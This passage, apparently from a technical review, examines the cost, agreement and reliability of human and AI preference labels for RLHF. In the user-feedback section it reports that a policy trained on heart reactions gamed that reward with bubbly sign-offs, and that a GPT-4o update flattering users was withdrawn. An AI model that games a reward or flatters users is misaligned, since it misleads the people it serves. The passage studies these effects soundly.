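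At that speed, a batch of 25,600 comparisons takes about 2,980 hours of work. If simpler comparisons took one minute each, a batch of the same size would take about 427 hours.

Prices are much harder to establish. In the 2026 version of the book chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert, a practitioner, estimates that a smaller six-week contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. Lambert doesn't give the number of comparisons this covers, so the price per label is unknown. Lambert also expects buyers to throw out more of the early batches than of later ones, which raises the cost of each usable label. For mathematics and coding, buyers have to book annotators weeks ahead.

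Payments to study volunteers give a rough lower figure. *DxHF* paid each participant £6 for a session of about half an hour with ten comparisons, which is £12 an hour, or 60 pence per comparison including the tutorials and a questionnaire. At that hourly rate, a one-minute judgment would cost 20 pence and a 419-second one about £1.40, before any vendor's fee. Specialists presumably cost more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required annotators to have a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions and software work experience for code questions, but gives no prices.

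### How often annotators agree

Two people who guess between two responses agree half the time. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If both labels are equally common, a kappa of 0.43 corresponds to about 71% agreement.

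Four studies measured how much annotators agreed with one another. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, had up to ten annotators compare answers from models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. CH-Wang and colleagues had all four of their annotators label the same 100 items. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, includes a check on 300 samples. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports.

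| Study | Year | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Boubdir and colleagues | 2023 | about 70% |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 2025 | κ = 0.47, or roughly 74% |
| *TaP* | 2025 | nearly 80% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | 2026 | 71.4% (κ = 0.43) |

Long material takes more time to judge, but these figures do not suggest that people agree on it much less. Agreement seems to depend more on the subject. For the research reports, kappa was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.48 on science and technology, but 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. Judging a report on the arts depends more on taste than judging one on law, where experts can check the claims.

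The table can't show whether agreement falls as models improve, because the tasks changed along with the models. The best evidence is still from Meta's work on Llama 2, where annotators rated a growing share of pairs as nearly tied.

Some published agreement figures are much higher because the researchers calculated them after removing disagreements. Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those lay more than two points apart. After this filtering, they report a kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 pairs, using a version that penalises large disagreements more. The value barely differs between general questions, science and code.

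This filter would make even random ratings look reliable. If three annotators rated every pair at random, 28% of the pairs would pass the filter, and kappa on those pairs would be about 0.8. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.39 for the unfiltered ratings of HelpSteer2, the previous dataset in the series. The filtered preference labels for HelpSteer2 have a kappa of 0.88, although they come from a somewhat different rating task.

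Agreement between annotators can also understate how accurate a reward model could become. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* is too pessimistic in treating its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels. Suppose each expert independently picks the majority's favourite 83% of the time. Two experts then agree in about 72% of cases, but a model that always predicts the majority's favourite matches a single expert in 83%.

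### Mistakes and real differences

A developer should average out careless labels but may want to preserve real differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell the two apart in two datasets with several labels per pair of responses. Not counting slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded one or more likely causes for each.

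| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects annotators' individual preferences rather than mistakes. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. Many pairs differ in length, so a careless label on such a pair would look like a preference about length.

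A more direct test is to ask the same people twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. If people reverse themselves that often, two people with identical tastes would disagree in about a third of cases, so much of the disagreement between annotators could come from instability rather than different values. But the sample is small, with a margin of error of about 11 points, and the task concerned how a model uses what it remembers about a user, which may be unusually hard to judge.

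Participants were more consistent when they had first rated a response "much better" (34 of 46) than "slightly better" (17 of 29), so the researchers used only the strong preferences to test models. That is a sensible precaution, but with so few comparisons the gap could easily be due to chance.

Confusing annotators' mistakes with real differences of opinion affects the reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one response about as decisively when annotators are divided as when they agree, even when trained on every individual label. In their tests, a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response was better at picking out the divided pairs, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

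Accurately measuring how divided people are takes many labels. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human judgments per item on open-ended requests and found that some items split people far more than others. But if 60% of people prefer one response, an estimate from 25 labels has a standard error of about ten percentage points, which is too large to rule out an even split.

### One label on many pairs or several on few

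A developer who can collect 3,000 labels can label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. Suppose every pair has a better response and each annotator identifies it 80% of the time. A single label then gives 0.28 bits of information about which response is better. Three labels on the same pair give 0.59 bits in total, or 0.20 per label, because the later ones partly repeat the first. If the developer keeps only the majority vote, this falls to 0.17 bits per label. Labeling each pair once is therefore more efficient for training, provided that new pairs cost little to generate.

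Nie and colleagues' 2026 report on Meta's chat characters describes an experiment in which three annotators judged each pair of responses in a sample from user conversations. The team then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs with unanimous labels, every label including the contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair. They tested each model against single labels and against unanimous ones. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, first for a model that scores each response separately and then for one that reads both together.

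| Training labels | Single-label test | Unanimous test |
|---|---|---|
| None from this sample | 59.01 / 59.10 | 66.84 / 67.08 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.02 / 60.60 | 70.86 / 72.87 |
| All labels | 58.94 / 61.50 | 70.59 / 72.08 |
| One random label per pair | 60.18 / 60.70 | 70.96 / 72.50 |

Training on one label per pair worked about as well as training only on pairs where all three annotators agreed, so the two extra labels added almost nothing. Nie and colleagues did not use the saved labeling effort to label new pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much better a larger single-label dataset would be.

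The extra labels were far more useful for testing. Training on unanimous pairs raised the first model's accuracy from 66.84% to 70.86% on the unanimous test but left it unchanged on the single-label test. A team with only single labels might have concluded that the new data didn't help. The contrast was less sharp for the model that reads both responses, which gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on the single-label test and 5.0 to 5.8 on the unanimous test.

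The unanimous test leaves out the pairs on which people differ. It can show that a reward model has learned the common view, but not whether it handles disagreement well. Nie and colleagues also warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in training than judgments of how engaging a reply is.

### Getting more from an annotator's time

Boubdir and colleagues tried to save effort by putting the most decisive comparisons first. For each prompt, they measured the difference between the probabilities that two models gave to the successive tokens of their own answers, and showed annotators the pairs with the largest differences first. Among the top 20% of pairs, this produced up to 54% fewer ties than random order.

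The aim was to rank models with fewer labels, and nobody trained a model on the results. The measure also compares the two models' confidence at each position, not what they wrote, so it would score two contradictory answers as similar if they were written with equal confidence. An embedding distance would probably suit preference data better.

Tournament pairing matches items that are likely to be close. In a Swiss tournament, each player meets an opponent with a similar record in every round. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, propose a variant called Swiss InfoGain, which favours pairs with the largest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first item wins. They tested it on 100 items with invented quality scores and simulated all the labels. The method needed just under 2,500 comparisons on average. Random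 pairing recovered the true scores more accurately but needed more than 17,500 comparisons.

That sevenfold saving applies to ranking a fixed set of items. A developer instead has a handful of responses to each of many thousands of prompts, and wants a reward model that works on new prompts. In a tournament, items also can't be paired for the next round until the results of the current one are in.

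Another approach gets several comparisons from one decision. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface that sorts short clips of simulated robots into groups, from which an annotator chooses the better group. Each choice yields at most as many training pairs as there are clips in the larger group. In 34 minutes, its developers produced 1,032 preferences and taught a one-legged robot a double backflip.

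In tests with simulated users, the interface led to final rewards 69% higher than ordinary pairwise comparison, partly because it collected more preferences. When the developers gave every method the same number of preferences, the interface's lead could have been due to chance, and a version that chose the groups automatically did worse than pairwise comparison. People can take in several clips of a falling robot at a glance, but they would have to read every response in a group of texts.

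In a user study in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), participants guided a system's settings by giving their opinions. Comparing two options took less time per item and fewer rounds than rating one at a time. Simply showing more options at once to rate or rank brought no significant improvement, though a hybrid design led to better results than pairs.

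For long texts, the most promising idea is to ask annotators for more detail once they have done the reading. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators choose the better of two answers, mark the passages they liked or disliked, and tick reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the choice alone. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one, and each rewrite formed a new training pair with the version before it. On average, one session could yield 10.4 pairs instead of one.

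People compared the responses of 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on each kind of data. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, the model trained on ordinary choices scored 1465 and the one trained on stepwise rewrites scored 1634. Most of the gain did not come from having more pairs, since the score was still 1620 when the number of rewrites was cut to match the other methods. However, the size of the gain is uncertain because the annotators never confirmed that each rewrite was an improvement, and the evaluation used only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts.

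An interface can also make it easier to choose between responses. *DxHF* tests one that uses a language model to break both responses into separate claims, fade the less relevant ones and link those on the same topic. Participants using it agreed with the original dataset's preference label in 66.3% of cases, compared with 61.6% when they read plain text, but took 18 seconds longer. The original label is one person's judgment, so the gain may partly be a move towards the common view. The language model could also push many annotators towards the same mistake if it fades a claim that matters.

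### Checking and paying annotators

Developers usually check annotators by having an expert label some of the same pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why this works badly for preferences. Suppose an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of pairs with care and guesses the rest. The chance of agreeing with the expert is

$$\frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average of $4(p - \tfrac12)(p_e - \tfrac12)$, $p$ is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first response, and $p_e$ is the same chance for the expert. If both are 60% on every pair, $\bar{c}$ is only 0.04. A perfectly careful annotator then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 51.6% of the time. No affordable audit could separate them.

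Real datasets contain clearer pairs than this, but Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four public datasets, an audit would still have to cover 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even with the best theoretically possible test. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the company might as well pay the expert to label them instead.

They propose to show annotators some pairs twice. The chance that the two labels match is

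$$\frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is the share of carefully judged pairs on which the second label is no better than a fresh guess. Differences between people drop out of the formula. If $\delta$ is 0.2, a fully careful annotator matches their own labels 90% of the time and the one who guesses on a fifth of pairs 82%. About 200 repeated pairs would tell them apart with a 5% risk of error each way.

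This depends on careful people being consistent. If they match their earlier choices only 68% of the time, as in the three-day test, the two rates become 68% and 64%, and the check needs about 1,900 repeated pairs. The check also misses bad habits that are consistent, since someone who always picks the longer response without reading either would get a perfect score.

Liu and colleagues then ask how to base pay on such checks. In their model, annotators weigh the effort of careful work against what they expect to earn. They compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the measured match rate. Under both schemes, the company does worse than it would if it could see the annotator's effort directly. This shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with steadily rising pay, where $n$ is the number of checked labels, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$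 with a threshold bonus. Four times as many checks would cut the shortfall to a quarter of its size with steadily rising pay, but to somewhat less than half with a threshold bonus. The model's annotators are idealised, and real ones might respond to pay differently.

### Feedback from users

Users of a deployed product react to responses without being paid as annotators. But only some users react, and each reaction usually concerns a single response, with no alternative to compare it to. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart emoji, or "love" reaction, in Meta's AI assistant. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages received one. Their training set had a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. If none of the examples with hearts were repeats, collecting them took about 100 million messages.

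Researchers trained a small reward model to predict which responses users would give a heart, and tested it on ten earlier versions of the assistant. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. None of those versions had been trained to maximize the score, so the test does not show whether the score remains reliable once a policy is.

Next they trained three policies that differed only in the weight on this reward, and gave each to randomly chosen users. Compared with a weight of zero, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 by 28%. From a starting rate of 0.1%, the larger gain is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The replies became more bubbly. With too much weight on hearts, the policy learned to end replies with lines such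 as "Bye! Sending Love!"

This behaviour stems from how people use hearts. They often send one to end a conversation warmly, and seldom send one for a refusal, even when refusing was right. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But people who already enjoy the product would do both, so this correlation doesn't show that more hearts make anyone more satisfied.

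Nie and colleagues found similar problems with Meta's chat characters. They built models to predict five signals: whether the user continues within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. They kept only two, continuing and thumbs-up, and used them only to help select training responses. They give four reasons for keeping such signals out of reinforcement learning:

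- Users skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a useful question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- They tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply.
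- A reaction often reflects the mood of earlier turns instead of the latest reply.

The evidence for the two signals they kept is also modest. In a small study, both agreed closely with the reward model trained on annotators' choices, and their scores trended upward from version 7 to version 12. But version 12 was the release that failed with users despite excellent reward model scores, so signals that agree with a reward model may share its mistakes.

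In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI named a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely contributor. Unlike a careless annotator's mistake, a thumbs-up for a flattering answer may accurately record what the user enjoyed at that moment, so collecting more ratings will not remove the bias.

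User feedback shortens the wait for labels, but other delays remain. Han and colleagues needed one to two days on 256 high-end graphics processors for one round of reinforcement learning on the love reaction. Nie and colleagues tested each new version with users for seven days before judging it. Although reactions arrive within minutes, a team still needs about a week to catch a problem like version 12's before a full release.

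## Comparisons of AI labels with human labels

Developers who lack the time or money to collect enough human labels can train on AI labels instead. Mistakes in these labels affect a model that people will use, unlike a simulated annotator's mistakes in an experiment. Anthropic introduced the practice in 2022. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Anthropic trained a reward model on harmlessness labels from a language model and helpfulness labels from people.

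### Three kinds of AI annotator

A reward model trained on earlier human comparisons can score every new response. This is quick because ranking sixteen responses takes sixteen scores, whereas a judge that compares responses two at a time may need to read up to 120 pairs. But the reward model reflects only the preferences in its training data, which may be much older than the policy.

A general language model can also act as judge. The developer writes down the criteria, shows the model two responses and asks which is better. The developer can then change the standard by editing the prompt instead of collecting new data. The verdict can depend on which response comes first, so Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model about each pair 32 times, with the two responses in random order, and kept the majority verdict.

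Finally, the policy can judge its own responses, an approach called self-rewarding. This needs no second model, but nothing outside the policy corrects its biases. If it overrates long answers, it labels them as preferred and learns to write more of them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a related loop in which a reward model repeatedly cleaned up its own AI-labelled training data. After five rounds without human labels, its accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% on conversations from HH-RLHF and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries of Reddit posts.

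### Three rounds without new human labels

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) became a well-documented recipe for teams that could not pay annotators. Dong and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on public preference datasets. They then ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7.
2. The reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the winner of a pair and the lowest-scoring one the loser.
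3. The policy trains with DPO on the pairs from all rounds so far. It continues from the previous round's policy, which halves the training time, but the reference model stays the original one.

The table shows results on two tests in which a language model compares responses. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for response length, but Arena-Hard, as used here, does not.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
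|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Three rounds, with a penalty on length | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Three rounds, with another reward model (UltraRM-13B) | 20.7 | 24.3 |

The reward model was not trained on any new human preferences during the three rounds, so the gain over offline DPO suggests that old preferences are more useful when applied to new responses. Dong and colleagues suspect that this works because a model generalises better when judging responses than when writing them.

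But the gain depended on the reward model. With UltraRM-13B, three rounds did worse than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2. UltraRM's scores rose more with length (a correlation of 0.19, against 0.06 for the other reward model), and the policy trained on its labels wrote responses 14% longer. That policy also fitted its labels more closely in training, so labels that are consistent and easy to learn are not necessarily good.

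Researchers have since developed alternatives to a single frozen reward model. Asghari and colleagues keep updating their reward model as labels arrive. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) keeps several reward models and trains a router to choose one for each pair. The router learns from pairs with known labels, most usefully those that one reward model gets right and another gets wrong. The router can't help with a pair that all the reward models get wrong.

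### The same pairs with human and AI labels

The cleanest way to compare AI and human labels is to have AI and humans label the same responses to the same prompts. Xu and colleagues did this on two public datasets, with GPT-4o as the AI labeler. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on each set of labels, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's responses to 4,000 prompts with those of the model before DPO.

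| Source of labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, with many labels reversed by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o's labels were about as useful as the original human labels, and chance could explain the differences. On HH-RLHF, neither set of labels improved the policy much, so the similar results there are weak evidence that the labels are equally useful. A language model also judged the results, and it may favour policies trained on another language model's labels.

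For the last row, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the human labels and then reversed those that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. The higher win rates suggest that annotators chose many of the original labels carelessly. They could also mean that a policy learns more easily from a consistent rule, even one that overrides some people's real preferences.

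### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues asked which labels to buy with a fixed budget. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, a low figure based on what a 2022 project paid crowdworkers. A synthetic comparison, including the prompt and both responses, cost about one cent for general help and two cents for summaries. For general help, $1,000 therefore buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

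They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, first by imitating the preferred responses and then with DPO. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat all the human datasets for general help. With $13,000, enough for 10,000 human comparisons, the best human dataset overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. The Llama model's win rate reached 59% with 10,000 human comparisons and 72% with synthetic ones. The Qwen model's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human comparisons, and it took about 6,000 to recover.

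Price explains only part of the synthetic data's advantage. Even with 12,000 human comparisons, the Qwen model performed worse than it did with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data, and $300 buys about 15,000 synthetic comparisons, a similar number. The datasets also contain different responses. A newer model wrote the synthetic summaries, while the human comparisons come from a 2020 project, and the policy learned to imitate the preferred responses in each dataset. The experiment can help someone choose between the datasets, but it doesn't show that the AI judge was more accurate than people.

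Another language model scored the policies. To check its judgments, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. They agreed with each other on 80% of the general comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons. The model's labels matched the two researchers' labels on 72% and 76% of the general comparisons, and on 78% and 66% of the summary comparisons. With 50 comparisons per task, each figure has a margin of error of more than 10 points.

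### Why agreement between AI judges is not accuracy

AI judges tend to agree with one another more than people do. In the 300-pair check in *TaP*, three people agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of pairs, while six language models did so on 90% to 96%. Agreement between a person and a model ranged from 74% to 90%. *TaP* presents the models' high agreement as evidence that their labels are reliable, but models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

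Two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Two copies of one model, for example, would agree on every pair, however poor its judgment. Suppose two different judges each match the majority human view on 80% of pairs. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only 68% of pairs. If they agree on 93%, they must both be wrong on 16.5% of pairs, which is more than four-fifths of each judge's mistakes.

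Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this happens. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded each judge's mistakes and calculated the average correlation between judges, $\bar\phi$. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is then

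$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine AI judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide as much information as 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this effective number above about 2.6. For human annotators, the effective number was 5.8.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%.

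Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which means these judges would make fewer mistakes on ordinary material. But the judges also shared mistakes on easier items and on a test of choosing the better of two responses, where the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, an average of 92% of the 32 verdicts on a general-help pair matched the majority. Repetition removes the effects of response order and random sampling, but not a consistent bias such as favoring long answers. To check a judge's accuracy, a developer has to compare its labels with human labels on the kind of pairs it will label.

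### Targeted human correction

If AI labels are mostly right, a developer can save money by having people check only the doubtful ones. Xu and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair using written criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. For each pair, the method subtracts the score of the response GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose.
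3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern. A gap near zero suggests a hard pair. A large negative gap suggests a mistake, and the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
4. People label a batch of doubtful pairs, starting where the automatic reversals stop.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat with the new scores.
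6. The last reward model labels the whole dataset, and the policy trains on the result with DPO.

Human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, or about 9,700 pairs, raised label accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. For the summaries, human labels on 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The policy trained on the corrected HH-RLHF labels won 58.1% of comparisons with the model before DPO, compared with 52.5% when people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Dividing the human labels between rounds worked better than collecting them all at once, but very small batches added little, so Xu and colleagues suggest about two rounds, which suits a vendor who delivers weekly.

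The claimed saving of 93% to 94% needs a large caveat, because nobody labelled anything during the experiment. The "human" labels came from the public datasets, after the reversals described above had made them match a reward model's ranking. Another reward model could probably learn that ranking from few examples. Real people's labels would be less consistent, and the method sends people the pairs they are most likely to disagree on.

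The method can also miss a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently. The reward model would learn the mistake as part of the general pattern, so the wrong labels would have large positive gaps and look reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of these labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data.

### Asking only when an ensemble disagrees

AERO makes a similar decision for each prompt during online training, asking the annotator only when its twenty reward heads are widely split over which response is best. Singhal and colleagues measure the split with

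$$-\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j,$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the share of heads that vote for response $j$. A unanimous vote scores 0, an 18-to-2 split 0.33 and an even split between two responses 0.69.

The cut-off changes with every batch of 128 prompts. AERO tries each way of dividing the batch into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group, and keeps the one that maximises

$$w_0 w_1 (u_0 - u_1)^2,$$

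where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the groups' shares of the batch and $u_0$ and $u_1$ their average scores. The share of prompts sent to the annotator ranged from 19% to 66%. The first eight batches all go to the annotator, because the heads start out random.

For the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. Only the policy, not the ensemble, trains on these labels.

AERO used 51% to 57% fewer annotator labels than online DPO over the same number of training steps, and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA, the closest earlier method. When Singhal and colleagues instead picked the same share of prompts at random to send to the annotator, the policy had a lower win rate for the same number of labels. The cut-off may still let through more prompts than necessary, since a single run that sent only 15% of prompts did at least as well with 10,400 labels as AERO did with about 27,000.

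Here too, a deterministic reward model simulated the human annotator, and the same model scored the win rates. Results on independent tests were less clear. On AlpacaEval 2, AERO clearly beat the other methods with one of the three policies and roughly tied with SEA with the other two. On Arena-Hard, its 8-billion-parameter policy scored 17.2% after the correction for style, compared with 17.0% before training.

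Singhal and colleagues also checked 6,381 of the ensemble's own labels. The annotator agreed with only 76.4% of them, even though these were the most confident pairs on the prompts with the least disagreement. All twenty heads share the same underlying model, so they can easily make the same mistakes.

### Choosing whom to ask

An AI judge may predict some people's preferences well and others' badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, therefore choose both the person to ask and the comparison to show them. A small language model reads a profile of each person and predicts the probability $\hat p$ that they prefer the first response. Three larger models make the same prediction, with average $\hat\mu$. The expected error of the small model's label is

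$$s = \hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2.$$

If the small model outputs 90%, $s$ is 0.41 when the larger ones average 50% and 0.09 when they all output 90% too. The method prioritizes comparisons with a large $s$, people whose labels are the least accurate so far, and any group the developer names. With the strongest setting in the main experiments, a person whose labels have an accuracy score of 0.6 counts about four times as much as one whose labels score 0.9.

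People label 20% of the comparisons, and the small model's predictions serve as labels for the rest. A policy trained only on AI labels predicts preferences less well than one trained only on true labels, and this method closed 75% to 86% of that gap. The people in the training experiments were simulated from written profiles. Like AERO, the method can't detect a mistake that all its models share. If they all wrongly predict that a religious person will prefer a secular answer, $s$ is small and nobody asks that person.

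| Method | Human labels saved | Result | Source of "human" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 93–94% | As good as using all the labels | Public datasets, with labels reversed to match a reward model |
| Singhal and colleagues | 51–57% | As good as online DPO or better | A reward model |
| Ding and colleagues | 80% | 75–86% of the gap recovered | Simulated people |

Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing human and synthetic data at a fixed budget of $13,000 never beat using the better source alone. This does not contradict the results of the three methods in the table, which use human labels where the AI label is most likely to be wrong, because Banerjee and colleagues combined two unrelated datasets.

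### Arguments for and against AI labels

The strongest practical argument for AI labels is that a model can produce them quickly enough to compare responses from the current policy. In online AI feedback, a method from 2024, a model labels a fresh pair of responses at every training step. Singhal and colleagues took this approach in their online DPO runs, with a reward model as judge, and raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.7% to 40.5%.

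However, a fixed judge can become outdated, as Meta's reward models did within about a month. Dong and colleagues also saw responses grow longer over their rounds. A developer can respond by retraining the judge on a small, steady supply of human labels, as AERO retrains its ensemble. But the standards of AERO's annotator never changed, so that experiment doesn't show how many labels would be enough with real people.

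AI labels are also attractive because developers can collect many of them. More labels average out a judge's random mistakes, but they don't reduce a bias that the labels share. Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data for general help brought little further gain after the first few hundred dollars, and one model got worse at the largest budget. They suspect that the limit came from using a single generator and a single judge.

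Human labels have biases too, and an AI judge can be the better choice for some subjects. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which used human annotators, reports that language models were more efficient and reliable on mathematics and coding, where an annotator may lack the expertise to spot a mistake. It therefore makes sense to divide labeling between people and AI partly by subject, while people still label some random pairs.

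AI labels can also reduce the variety of preferences in the data. Suppose 60% of people prefer a direct answer and 40% a gentle one. Human labels on many such pairs would split about 60 to 40, but an AI judge that takes a majority vote might choose the direct answer every time. A policy trained on those labels would learn that nobody wants the gentle one. Ding and colleagues avoid this in part by keeping the predicted probability as the label and predicting separately for each person. They also used public survey questions to test their way of choosing whom to ask, but they trained policies only on simulated people's preferences.

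## Measurements of computing cost and delay

A round has six stages: sampling responses, selecting pairs, labelling them, training the reward model, training the policy and evaluating the result. The table combines timings from several projects. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues trained the chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on eight H100 GPUs for *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), using a reward model in place of annotators. The Llama 2 figures come from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

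| Stage | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 21 seconds per training step | Chatbot |
| Selecting pairs | 172 seconds added per cycle | The two-stage rule of Oh and colleagues |
| Labelling | One week per batch | Llama 2 |
| Training the reward model | About 20 minutes for 10,000 comparisons | Calculated for 8 billion parameters on one H100 |
| Training the policy | 33 seconds per step | Chatbot |
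| Training the policy, sampling included | 18 to 37 hours per run | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
| Evaluation | Seven days per live test | Meta's chat characters |

Labelling and live tests take days, while the other stages take hours at most, or a day or two for a very large model. If a round included a week of labelling, a week of live testing and a training run as long as Llama 2's, the training run would take 5% to 10% of the time, so faster computing would barely shorten the round.

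Evaluation can take as much human effort as labelling. One human evaluation of Llama 2 covered about 4,000 prompts with three raters each, or about 12,000 judgments. To save time and money, Touvron and colleagues used reward-model scores to choose between most versions and kept human evaluation for the major ones. They also sampled responses from both the old and the new version for the next labelling batch, so they could compare the two versions without extra labelling.

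### Generation's share of training time

Each reinforcement-learning step for the largest Llama 2 model took about 330 seconds, and a run had 200 to 400 steps. Generation was at first about 20 times slower because Meta had split the model's weights across many GPUs, which had to exchange them on every pass through the model. Generation needs a pass for every token, while training needs only a few per batch. Meta addressed this by assembling the full weights on each machine before generating and freeing the memory afterwards.

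Ordinary training software is still inefficient at generating responses. Noukhovitch and colleagues needed about 60 seconds on four A100 GPUs to generate 1,024 responses with a standard training library. A specialised generation library took 11.5 seconds on one A100, about a twentieth of the GPU time.

With the specialised library, generation took 39% of each step for the chatbot. If generation had been 20 times slower, it would have taken 93%. For a 1-billion-parameter model learning school maths, generation took 12.2 of 25.5 seconds, or 48%, and checking the answers took 0.1 seconds.

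Generation takes a larger share of each step when a model writes long chains of reasoning. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured 97 seconds per step when generation and training took turns on six GPUs, and 26 seconds when they ran at the same time. When they ran at the same time, training used two of the GPUs and took no more than 26 seconds. Training should take no longer on all six, so generation and waiting for the slowest responses probably took over 70% of the 97 seconds.

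### Asynchronous training

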